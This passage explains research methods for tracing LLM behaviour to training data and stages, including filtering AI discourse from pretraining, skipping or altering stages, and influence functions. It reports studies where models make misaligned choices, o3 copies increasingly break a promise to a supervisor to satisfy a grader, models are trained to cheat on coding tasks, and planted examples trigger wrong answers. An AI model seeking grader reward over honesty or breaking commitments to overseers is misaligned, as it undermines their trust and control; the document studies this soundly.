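Before post-training, filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices by about 14 points on the article questions, and adding alignment text lowered it by about 35. Adding misalignment text throughout raised it by 6 points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions.

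### What the filter replaced and what the questions measured

The paper's subtitle is "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment". The word "causes" fits the experiments with added text better than the one with the filter.

The filter removed much more than stories about dangerous machines. It dropped any document that contained a technical term such as "large language model", the name of an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". "Machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that consisted mostly of an advertisement for a business networking course, followed by a remark about conflict between humans and another intelligent species. The fall from 45% to 31% may therefore be due to the loss of negative stories, neutral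 engineering text or something else these documents share. It may also be partly due to the replacement text, which repeated documents from the rest of the corpus. Training a model without a random 9.3% of documents would help to test that, as Misra and Mahowald did with random removals in their grammar experiments.

The test itself is a second source of doubt, because a model that often guesses will score close to 50% whatever its dispositions. Suppose two models guess on some questions and choose the misaligned action in 20% of the rest. If one guesses on 83% of the questions and the other on 37%, they will score about 45% and 31%. The unfiltered and filtered models got these same scores, so a difference in guessing alone could explain the filter's whole effect.

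This possibility has some support. Tice and colleagues found that the unfiltered model was the most prone to favour an answer for its position in the list. Averaging over both orders stops this habit from favouring either action, but the habit still pulls the score towards 50%. However, the filtered and unfiltered models did about equally well on seven general benchmarks after post-training, with averages of 0.48 and 0.49, which is evidence against a large difference in their ability to handle questions.

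Guessing can't explain the scores of 73.5% and 9.2% with added text, which are good evidence that the synthetic documents changed what the models chose. The models also learned something more general than a list of answers, because the effect was nearly as large on the textbook questions, for which there were no documents. The article questions alone couldn't have shown this, since each had about 2,800 documents, from which a model could have learned the test answers almost directly.

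It is harder to say how general the effect was, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, they got much weaker results. "AI discourse" is therefore too broad a name for the cause they found, which was dense text about AI systems in situations close to those of the test.

The term "self-fulfilling" adds the claim that models learn how AI systems are expected to behave and then behave that way. A model could instead have learned that one kind of action is the usual choice in such stories, whoever the character is. To separate these explanations, researchers could train models on the same documents rewritten with human employees in place of AI systems. If the effect were just as large, it would not require models to identify with the AI systems in the original documents.

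### Why text about AI is not necessary for misaligned choices

The filtered model still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the article questions. If the filter caught nearly all the text about AI, such text is not necessary for these choices. The researchers designed the filter's list to catch all 230 hand-labelled documents about hostile AI and similar conflicts. That is a reasonable check, though a list tuned on certain documents will perform better on those than on others.

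The result is less informative about dispositions. A model that guessed in 62% of cases and otherwise always chose the aligned action would also score 31%. Each question also describes the misaligned action and makes it look useful, so a model can pick it without having read about such behaviour in training. Similarly, when the biology questions included the abstract, the prompt supplied what the filter had removed.

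Another experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Earlier researchers had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four models, including the filtered one, showed this effect in answers they wrote themselves. Harmful advice in later training is thus an alternative way to produce misaligned behaviour that does not depend on large amounts of text about AI in pretraining, so it belongs to Y in Mackie's formula.

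### How later training changes the direction of the effect

From the base models alone, one would conclude that adding misalignment text throughout training slightly increases misaligned choices. After post-training, the effect reversed. The model with the added text chose the misaligned action in 26.9% of the article questions, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model. On the textbook questions, the rates were 19.0% and 29.2%. The difference had the same direction under all four system prompts the researchers tried.

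Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it more clearly, so that post-training can target it more easily. But when they added misalignment text only late in training, the model's final misalignment rate was about 45%, higher than the unfiltered model's. Whether misalignment text raises or lowers the final rate therefore depends on when it is added and what training follows, which makes the causal relation unstable in Woodward's sense.

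One comparison in the table isolates the effect of misalignment text in pretraining. The model with misalignment text throughout and the model with misalignment text in midtraining received the same synthetic documents in midtraining, but only the first also had 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining. The first model made a smaller share of misaligned choices both before post-training (50.8% against 67.2%) and after it (26.9% against 44.6%). Easier post-training cannot explain the difference that existed before post-training. The researchers also saw the share fall early in midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment text had not changed, and they have no clear explanation for this.

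The effect of filtering was more consistent in direction, but post-training shrank it on the article questions from 14 points to 4 when the models had no system prompt. When a system prompt told the models they were AI assistants, the gap was about 10 points. The measured contribution of text about AI to misaligned choices therefore depends on both later training and the prompt.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. Each recipe had only one training run, and the paper's error bars reflect variation between prompts, not between runs. The unfiltered model also continued from the pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance*, while the filtered model and those with text added throughout had new runs. Tice and colleagues cite other work in which training was fairly stable across random seeds, but they could not afford to check this for their own models. At their estimate of $35,000 per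 model, three more seeds for each of the four main recipes would cost about $420,000.

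## Leaving out or replacing a training stage

Tice and colleagues found that post-training could reverse the effect of text added earlier, so explaining a behaviour also means asking what each training stage contributes. The obvious experiment is to skip a stage, but the result is harder to interpret than that of removing a data source. Skipping supervised fine-tuning, for example, removes four things at once: new text, an objective computed only on the model's responses, extra compute, and a format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

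Each later stage also starts from the model that the earlier stage produced. Suppose the developers of the flattering assistant skip supervised fine-tuning and go straight to preference training. Given a user's opinion, the base model may continue it with more opinions, so the raters have to choose between two rambling responses. If the finished assistant does not flatter, this may be because it never saw the fine-tuning examples, or because the raters never saw a flattering answer to reward.

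A training stage can contribute to a behaviour in three ways. It creates the behaviour if the model could not produce it before. It elicits the behaviour if the model could already produce it but rarely did. It preserves the behaviour if the model already had it and would otherwise have lost it. In all three cases, skipping the stage can make the behaviour disappear. To tell creating from eliciting, developers can try to get the behaviour from the model as it was before the stage, using a method that could not have taught it, such as a short instruction in the prompt. To test for preserving, they have to check whether the behaviour existed before the stage.

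### Reasoning without prior fine-tuning

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, earlier progress in reasoning depended heavily on demonstrations by people. The developers skipped that stage in a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They gave a base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and told it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a rule-based program rewarded correct answers and correct use of the tags. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares these responses with each other:

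advantage of a response = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked and revised its own work.

If even one model achieves strong mathematical reasoning without supervised fine-tuning, then supervised fine-tuning is not necessary for it. This does not show that worked solutions are unnecessary, because pretraining text can contain them too.

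DeepSeek-R1-Zero also produced text that mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, and it did less well at writing and general questions. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers brought back supervised fine-tuning, starting with thousands of conversational examples. They also added reward models for helpfulness and safety, and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Because they made these changes together, comparing the two models does not show which improvements needed supervised fine-tuning.

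### Following instructions without instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the usual fine-tuning a base model needs before it follows instructions. They trained one version on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted, and others on a single narrow task. A language model then compared each version's responses with those of a normally tuned version of the same model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

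| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Requests for poems, with the poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on responses with the instructions deleted cannot teach a model which response belongs to which instruction. The base models had apparently learned this already. Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than another instruction's response in 80.4% of cases before any tuning, and in 77.4% after normal tuning. The chess result is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning would have the same effect.

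Hewitt and colleagues also tried three hand-written rules that adjusted Llama-2-7B's output without any training. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain no recipes or biographies, so they must have elicited an ability that pretraining had created.

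Developers often include instruction data in pretraining, which would make the results less surprising. But this OLMo model was pretrained without intentionally added instruction data, and it behaved much like Llama. In these experiments, the substitutes were enough to make the models follow instructions, but none gave answers as good as those from normal instruction tuning.

### Rewards that carry no information

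Researchers can also keep a stage and remove one of its ingredients. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept reinforcement learning on mathematics but removed the information about which answers were right. They worked with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test. Rewarding correct answers raised this score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

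Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because GRPO limits how far an update may change a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 may move between 0.4 and 0.6, and outside this range random rewards push it back on average. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often.

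Shao and colleagues identify one such habit, which is to reason in Python code without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. These figures reproduce the initial score and also limit how much the habit can explain:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4

1.00 × 60.9 + 0.00 × 28.0 = 60.9

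If every answer used code and code answers stayed as accurate as before, the score would rise by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks even though the model almost never used code, so using code is not necessary for the effect.

Prompt format probably explains some of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without that format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding a single worked example to the prompt, with no training, raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, a larger gain than the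 coin-toss reward produced.

The model may also have memorised the test. When Wu and colleagues showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test published after the model's release, its rate was 0%. They then trained it on newly generated calculations, where only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. They concluded that random rewards had merely helped the model retrieve leaked answers.

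The evidence of leakage is strong, but besides being new, the calculations differed from MATH-500 in being long sums with decimal answers. The reward for correct answers also now depended on how close the model's answer was. A later reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), argues that its own training data were clean because they do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. That does not address leaked test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the explanation in dispute.

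Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence that leakage is not necessary. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on them with random rewards. Starting from an early midtraining checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, eight runs gained an average of 26.8 points. Four of those runs produced most of the gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%.

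In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the successful runs must have elicited an existing ability.

### Varying several stages together

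Nobody outside the company knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models of 100 million weights entirely on generated word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and measured how often a model solved a problem with every step correct at least once in 128 attempts.

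Zhang and colleagues found that, on problems of the lengths used in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt but not over 128 attempts, so it only made existing solutions more likely. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the 128-attempt score on problems with up to 20, where the base model had scored close to zero. They call this a true gain in capability and found it only when the training problems went slightly beyond what pretraining had covered.

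Even 128 attempts cannot fully separate creating from eliciting. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸

This is about 1% if p is 1 in 10,000, and about 92% if p is 1 in 50. Raising the probability of a very rare solution therefore looks like creating a new ability. The difference may not matter to a developer, since a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of little use, but it would matter to a safety team asking whether a dangerous ability was already present.

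Zhang and colleagues also varied pretraining while keeping reinforcement learning the same. Their models learned long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but saw only the simplest problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations. In this recipe, some pretraining exposure to the second setting was therefore necessary for reinforcement learning to work there.

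They also compared midtraining with reinforcement learning at equal compute. This requires converting between the two, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training text. They counted six responses per question, 2,048 tokens per response and a factor of 5/3 for the extra work, so one question used as much compute as 20,480 tokens of midtraining. At equal compute, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The measured effect of skipping midtraining depends on whether the developer uses the saved compute for the next stage.

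*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that earlier studies that added instruction data to pretraining had not tested whether the gains remained after reasoning-heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

An earlier stage can also affect reinforcement learning both by changing the model and by changing the answers the model writes and then learns from. To separate these effects, Mao and colleagues took one copy of OLMo-2 from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They saved answers from each copy and assigned random rewards to those answers once. They then trained both copies on both sets of answers, with 16 runs for each combination.

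| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy trained on them | Initial accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before midtraining | Before midtraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Before midtraining | During midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| During midtraining | Before midtraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| During midtraining | During midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

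Changing only the trained copy added 3.9 points to the average gain, and changing only the answers added 2.3. Changing both added 13.1, more than the two separate effects combined. The runs varied so much that the exact numbers are uncertain, but midtraining seems to have helped through both the trained copy and the answers.

Midtraining was not necessary for learning these problems, though. When Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the copy from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points on average. Midtraining mattered much more when the rewards were random, but even then it did not help reliably. Across twelve copies from different points in midtraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

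### Behaviour that later training erases

A model can also learn something and lose it before training ends. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a network of 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". By step 925 it chose "she" in 94% of these tests. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the text still contained evidence for the rule that the pronoun matches the name. It still chose "he" after "Tom cried because", so it had not lost the construction. The general preference for "he" in web text had displaced the rule.

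Models trained on web text learned the rule but lost it later in training, so someone who tested only the finished models would wrongly conclude that they had never learned it. Models trained on simple children's stories, where "she" follows female names far more often, kept the rule in all nine runs.

Stories differ from web pages in many ways, so Li and Sreedhar also compared edited versions of the stories, in which they changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel. Changing half the cases lowered accuracy on this rule from 96% to 67%, and changing all of them lowered it to zero. This edit is a stronger intervention than removing the cases, because it turns evidence for the rule into evidence against it.

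The opposite edit, adding examples of "she" after female names to the web text, did not restore the pronoun rule, even at three times their frequency in the stories. Frequent examples were therefore not sufficient in that text, and Li and Sreedhar do not identify what else was missing. Model size is another background condition. In the public Pythia family, the smaller models lost the pronoun rule, but those with 410 million weights or more kept it.

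Post-training can cause losses too. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) further trained seven released models, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. It tested separately what the models could do, what they tended to do by default, and how reliably they carried out instructions. After legal training, one model's score on a general knowledge test rose by 0.4% while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, a loss that the knowledge test alone would have missed.

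Fine-tuning on instructions caused the largest losses. Preference training caused smaller ones and, when it followed fine-tuning, partly reversed the damage. A developer who skipped preference training would see lower scores and might conclude that preference training creates skills the model already had before fine-tuning.

Thede and colleagues attribute the milder losses to preference training as a method, but the two stages also used different data. Fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist domain, and preference training used 126,000, 40% of them specialist. The general examples may have retaught some skills. Giving both methods the same prompts and preferred answers would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

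### A disposition that grows during one stage

Retraining a leading model without reinforcement learning would be very expensive, but its developer can compare copies saved at different points in the reinforcement learning run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four such copies from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had come to seek reward from its grader, the program that scores its answers.

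As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model false beliefs under which the two would behave differently. They fine-tuned one version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents with these preferences swapped. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

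| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the later copy had just absorbed the documents better. They used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set users against leadership and each against European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during the run, while the differences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The growth was clear on two of their four main tests and mixed on the other two.

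All four copies come from one run, so they share the same pretraining and everything else before the first copy. The comparison is good evidence that the disposition became stronger during this stretch of training. It cannot show which part of reinforcement learning was responsible, because the model's skills and the length of its reasoning also changed. It also cannot show that reinforcement learning created the disposition, because even the first copy had already been through some reinforcement learning.

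Skipping reinforcement learning would instead test whether the rest of the recipe would have produced the same disposition anyway. If another stage could produce it as a backup, as in preemption, the final model might still favour the grader. But that experiment alone would not show when the disposition arose in the original model. A model without reinforcement learning might also be too poor at coding to finish the task, in which case a low rate of broken promises would be weak evidence of honesty.

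Adding a stage gives further evidence. Højmark and colleagues tested two models before and after reinforcement learning that had taught them to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards cheating can therefore strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. These results don't establish whether such training explains the change in o3.

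Other laboratory reports from 2026 also track this disposition through training. Højmark and colleagues review that evidence, including Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal signals away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the representation affected behaviour during training, but tracing its origin to one stage would still require a run without that stage or with a changed version of it. For o3, OpenAI could start from the early copy and use the same amount of compute for supervised fine-tuning on the same coding problems. If the preference for the grader grew just as much, reinforcement learning would not be necessary for that growth.

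## Scores that estimate what removing training data would do

OpenAI could test how o3 came to favour its grader with one or two extra training runs, but finding out which of a million documents made an assistant flatter its users would take a million runs. Training data attribution replaces those runs with a calculation on the finished model. The resulting score looks like an ablation result, for example that the assistant would flatter less if a certain forum thread were removed. To interpret it that way, readers need to know which removal the score estimates and how often actual retraining confirms the estimate.

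### From one removal to a formula

The leave-one-out effect is the change in behaviour when developers remove one training example and retrain:

leave-one-out effect = behaviour of the full model − behaviour of the model retrained without the example

A positive effect means that the example supported the behaviour. The influence function estimates this effect without retraining. It comes from statistics, where Frank Hampel introduced it in 1974 to measure how far one data point sways an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula from the leave-one-out effect, in steps that come down to this:

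1. Treat training as a search for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the n training examples.
2. Add the loss on one example to that average once more, multiplied by a small number ε. Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share, which amounts to removing it.
3. At the lowest point, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. This must stay true as ε changes, so the best weights have to move just far enough to cancel the slope that the extra term adds.
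4. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves. A matrix called the Hessian, H, records this curvature. For each unit of ε, the weights move by −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the example's loss (the list of its slopes, one for each weight).
5. Multiply by −1/n to get the movement for a full removal, and then by the gradient of the behaviour to turn a change in weights into a change in behaviour.

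Researchers usually measure the behaviour by the loss on one particular reply. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to give the reply, so they subtract in the opposite order, and the formula becomes

estimated effect = (1/n) × (gradient of the loss on the reply) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the example)

The estimate extends a straight line from the current model, while the true effect follows a curve. Suppose a model has a single weight, always predicts that weight's value, and learns by minimising the squared error on ten numbers that average 50. Its weight will be 50. If one of the numbers is 95, the formula predicts that removing it will move the weight by (50 − 95)/10 = −4.5, to 45.5. The remaining nine numbers add up to 405, so the true new weight is 405/9 = 45.

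### What the formula measures in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and many combinations of weights fit the data equally well. The loss is therefore flat in some directions, and H has no inverse. The size of H is another obstacle, since a network with 100 million weights gives it 10¹⁶ entries.

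Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a simpler matrix with no negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal to make it invertible. Roger Grosse and colleagues did this for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

A year earlier, Juhan Bae and colleagues had shown in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that this repair changes what the formula measures. The repaired formula describes how the finished weights would respond if one minimised the sum of three terms:

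(average shift in predictions on the training examples) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)² + ε × (loss on the chosen example)

The first term measures the shift with the Bregman divergence, which is the difference between the new loss and a linear estimate of it from the old prediction. When ε is negative, the third term makes the model worse at the chosen example, while the first two keep the model close to its current state. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that, for small changes, the repaired formula solves this problem exactly rather than approximating a solution to the original one.

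A high score therefore means that the finished model's behaviour is sensitive to one example. It does not show what would have happened in a run that never included the example. Suppose preference training would have made the assistant flatter users even without the forum text. The calculation cannot reveal this backup cause, because it starts from weights that the forum text has already shaped and does not rerun preference training.

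### Duplicates, partners and shared credit

Exact leave-one-out effects would still be hard to interpret, because removing one example from the full recipe misses any cause that has a substitute. A popular alternative from game theory is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the behaviour when an example is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time.

Take two documents, A and B, and a behaviour that scores 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the documents are duplicates and either is enough, whichever arrives first gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both are needed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each document arrives first in half of the orders, so all the Shapley values are 1/2. The pairwise interaction separates the two cases:

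interaction = score with both − score with only A − score with only B + score with neither

| How A and B produce the behaviour | Leave-one-out effects | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

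With two documents, a document's Shapley value is the average of the effect of removing it from the full recipe and the effect of adding it to the empty one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects. The average doesn't show this difference, which distinguishes a replaceable cause from a required one.

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so a company could use them to divide a payment among the people who supplied its data. They are less helpful to a safety team that wants to remove the behaviour, because they are the same in the first and third rows, even though the team has to delete both documents in the first row and only one in the third.

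Pairwise interactions can also miss redundancy. Suppose any one of three interchangeable documents is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing two from the full set leaves the third, so the pair's interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If the third document is already absent, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Averaging the two cases gives −1/2, which reveals the redundancy, but the number of cases doubles with each additional document.

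### Near-duplicates in a language model

Training text contains many near-duplicate passages. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, studied how these change leave-one-out effects. They used 1,500 question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, the original and four copies that each had one answer token replaced at random.

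Meeus and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records. They measured a record's influence on itself as its average loss under models that did not train on it, minus its average loss under models that did. This self-influence was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates.

The models had nevertheless memorised the duplicated records better. When prompted with the question, they wrote answers whose similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.363 for records with near-duplicates and 0.070 for unique ones. Someone using self-influence to screen for privacy risks would have judged the more easily extracted records safer.

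Random halves also make the measured drop smaller than it would be in a single removal from the full data. Each of the four near-duplicates had an even chance of being in a given half, so about one in 16 of the models that lacked the original also lacked all four and had no substitute for it.

A second statistic, the ratio of the largest influence on a record to the second largest, helps to spot substitutes. It averaged 9.1 for unique records and only 1.3 for records with near-duplicates. In a similar experiment with photographs, Meeus and colleagues looked for the images with the lowest ratios. The first image on their list had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and another, nearly identical training image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The ratio is less useful for a fact that appears in hundreds of documents, because then no single document needs to have much influence.

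### Scoring groups of examples

Developers usually want to know about a whole data source, and the simplest way to score one is to add up the scores of its examples. In the model with one weight, suppose two of the ten numbers are 95. The two estimates add to −9, but the other eight numbers average 38.75, so the true change from removing both is −11.25. The sum understates the change because each estimate is calculated with the other 95 still in the data.

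Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group. The term is positive if the weight changes from removing each example alone would affect the behaviour similarly. They measure behaviour by a loss, so a positive term predicts that removing both examples will raise the loss by more than the two single removals combined. This corresponds to the interaction of −1 in the table, with the sign reversed.

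The estimates were compared with actual retraining in six small settings, from logistic regression to an image classifier, using groups of similar examples that are known to be difficult. The new estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the plain sum in all six, improving rank correlation by up to 0.67.

Ignoring redundancy made the fine-tuned model much worse. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. On school mathematics, the model scored 46.8% after training on a random selection, but only 19.4% when they chose the examples with the highest individual scores. It scored 52.7% when they included the pairwise term. Examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble each other, so the selection covers too little.

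The correction refines only the step from weights to behaviour, and still adds up the separate weight shifts. In the one-weight model, if the behaviour is the prediction itself, the whole error lies in the weight shift, so the correction changes nothing. It would also miss a pair of duplicates that the model has learned perfectly, because the gradient of each is then close to zero, and so is any interaction calculated from the two gradients.

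Other teams avoid the sum. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a group by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without it, which they calculate with a simplified statistical model of the network. A second copy of a document adds little information, so it raises the group's score only slightly. The score has no sign, so a high score shows that a group is informative about a prediction but not whether it pushed the prediction up or down. The version they use also does not depend on the labels.

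*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained image generator and uses unlearning to remove a whole group of training images, such as one artistic style. It then compares how well the original and unlearned models account for a given picture. On a small image dataset, this method was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified the main contributing group more reliably than adding up scores for individual images. Like retraining without one group, it can give a low score to each of two styles that substitute for each other.

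### When methods disagree because the questions differ

Attribution methods often rank the same training examples in very different orders. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores can differ even when they are calculated exactly, so the usual explanation, that some methods approximate badly, does not cover every case. An influence score has a definite meaning only once researchers have fixed how they measure the behaviour, what they do to the example, and how the model then trains.

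To isolate these choices, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images. Its loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate the effects without the usual approximations. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Original choice | Changed to | Agreement (τ) |
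|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: loss on the test image | Lead of the right class over its strongest rival | 0.747 |
| Behaviour: loss on the test image | Raw score of the right class | 0.408 |
| Intervention: remove the example | Give it slightly more weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention: remove the example | Give it much more weight | 0.771 |
| Training: one step | Five steps | 0.957 |
| Training: one step | Let the weights settle at the new optimum | 0.043 |

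A τ of 0.408 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.043 means they agree on about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In these cases the rankings differ without either being wrong, because they concern different removals or different effects of the same removal, much as two ablations with different background conditions do. Approximation error was a separate problem, and for most measures it grew with the size of the change.

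For language models, the choice of which behaviour to measure can change which training documents appear most responsible for it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with worked explanations, after giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 the explanation for a different question. They scored how well each method ranked the corrupted examples at the top, on a scale where random order gets about 0.1 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For wrong answers, measures based on the answer token scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. For wrong explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better. One method scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with a measure based on the answer.

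They also ran a test with a cause they had planted. In 500 of 5,000 examples, they paired a certain phrase in a certain context with a wrong answer, and the fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer in 80.9% of such cases. The best combination of method and measure selected 500 examples, about 84% of them planted. Removing those 500 reduced the rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% that resulted from removing all the planted examples. About 80 planted examples remained in the data, which was too few to sustain the behaviour in this recipe.

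In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own later training data, so a researcher estimating the effect of one answer must also choose whether to keep the later answers fixed or regenerate them. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for flattering a user early in training. If the researcher cancels that answer's effect on the weights but replays the later answers unchanged, the habit of flattery may form anyway, because most of those answers are flattering. If the altered model generates new answers instead, it may flatter less often, receive fewer rewards for flattery and never acquire the habit.

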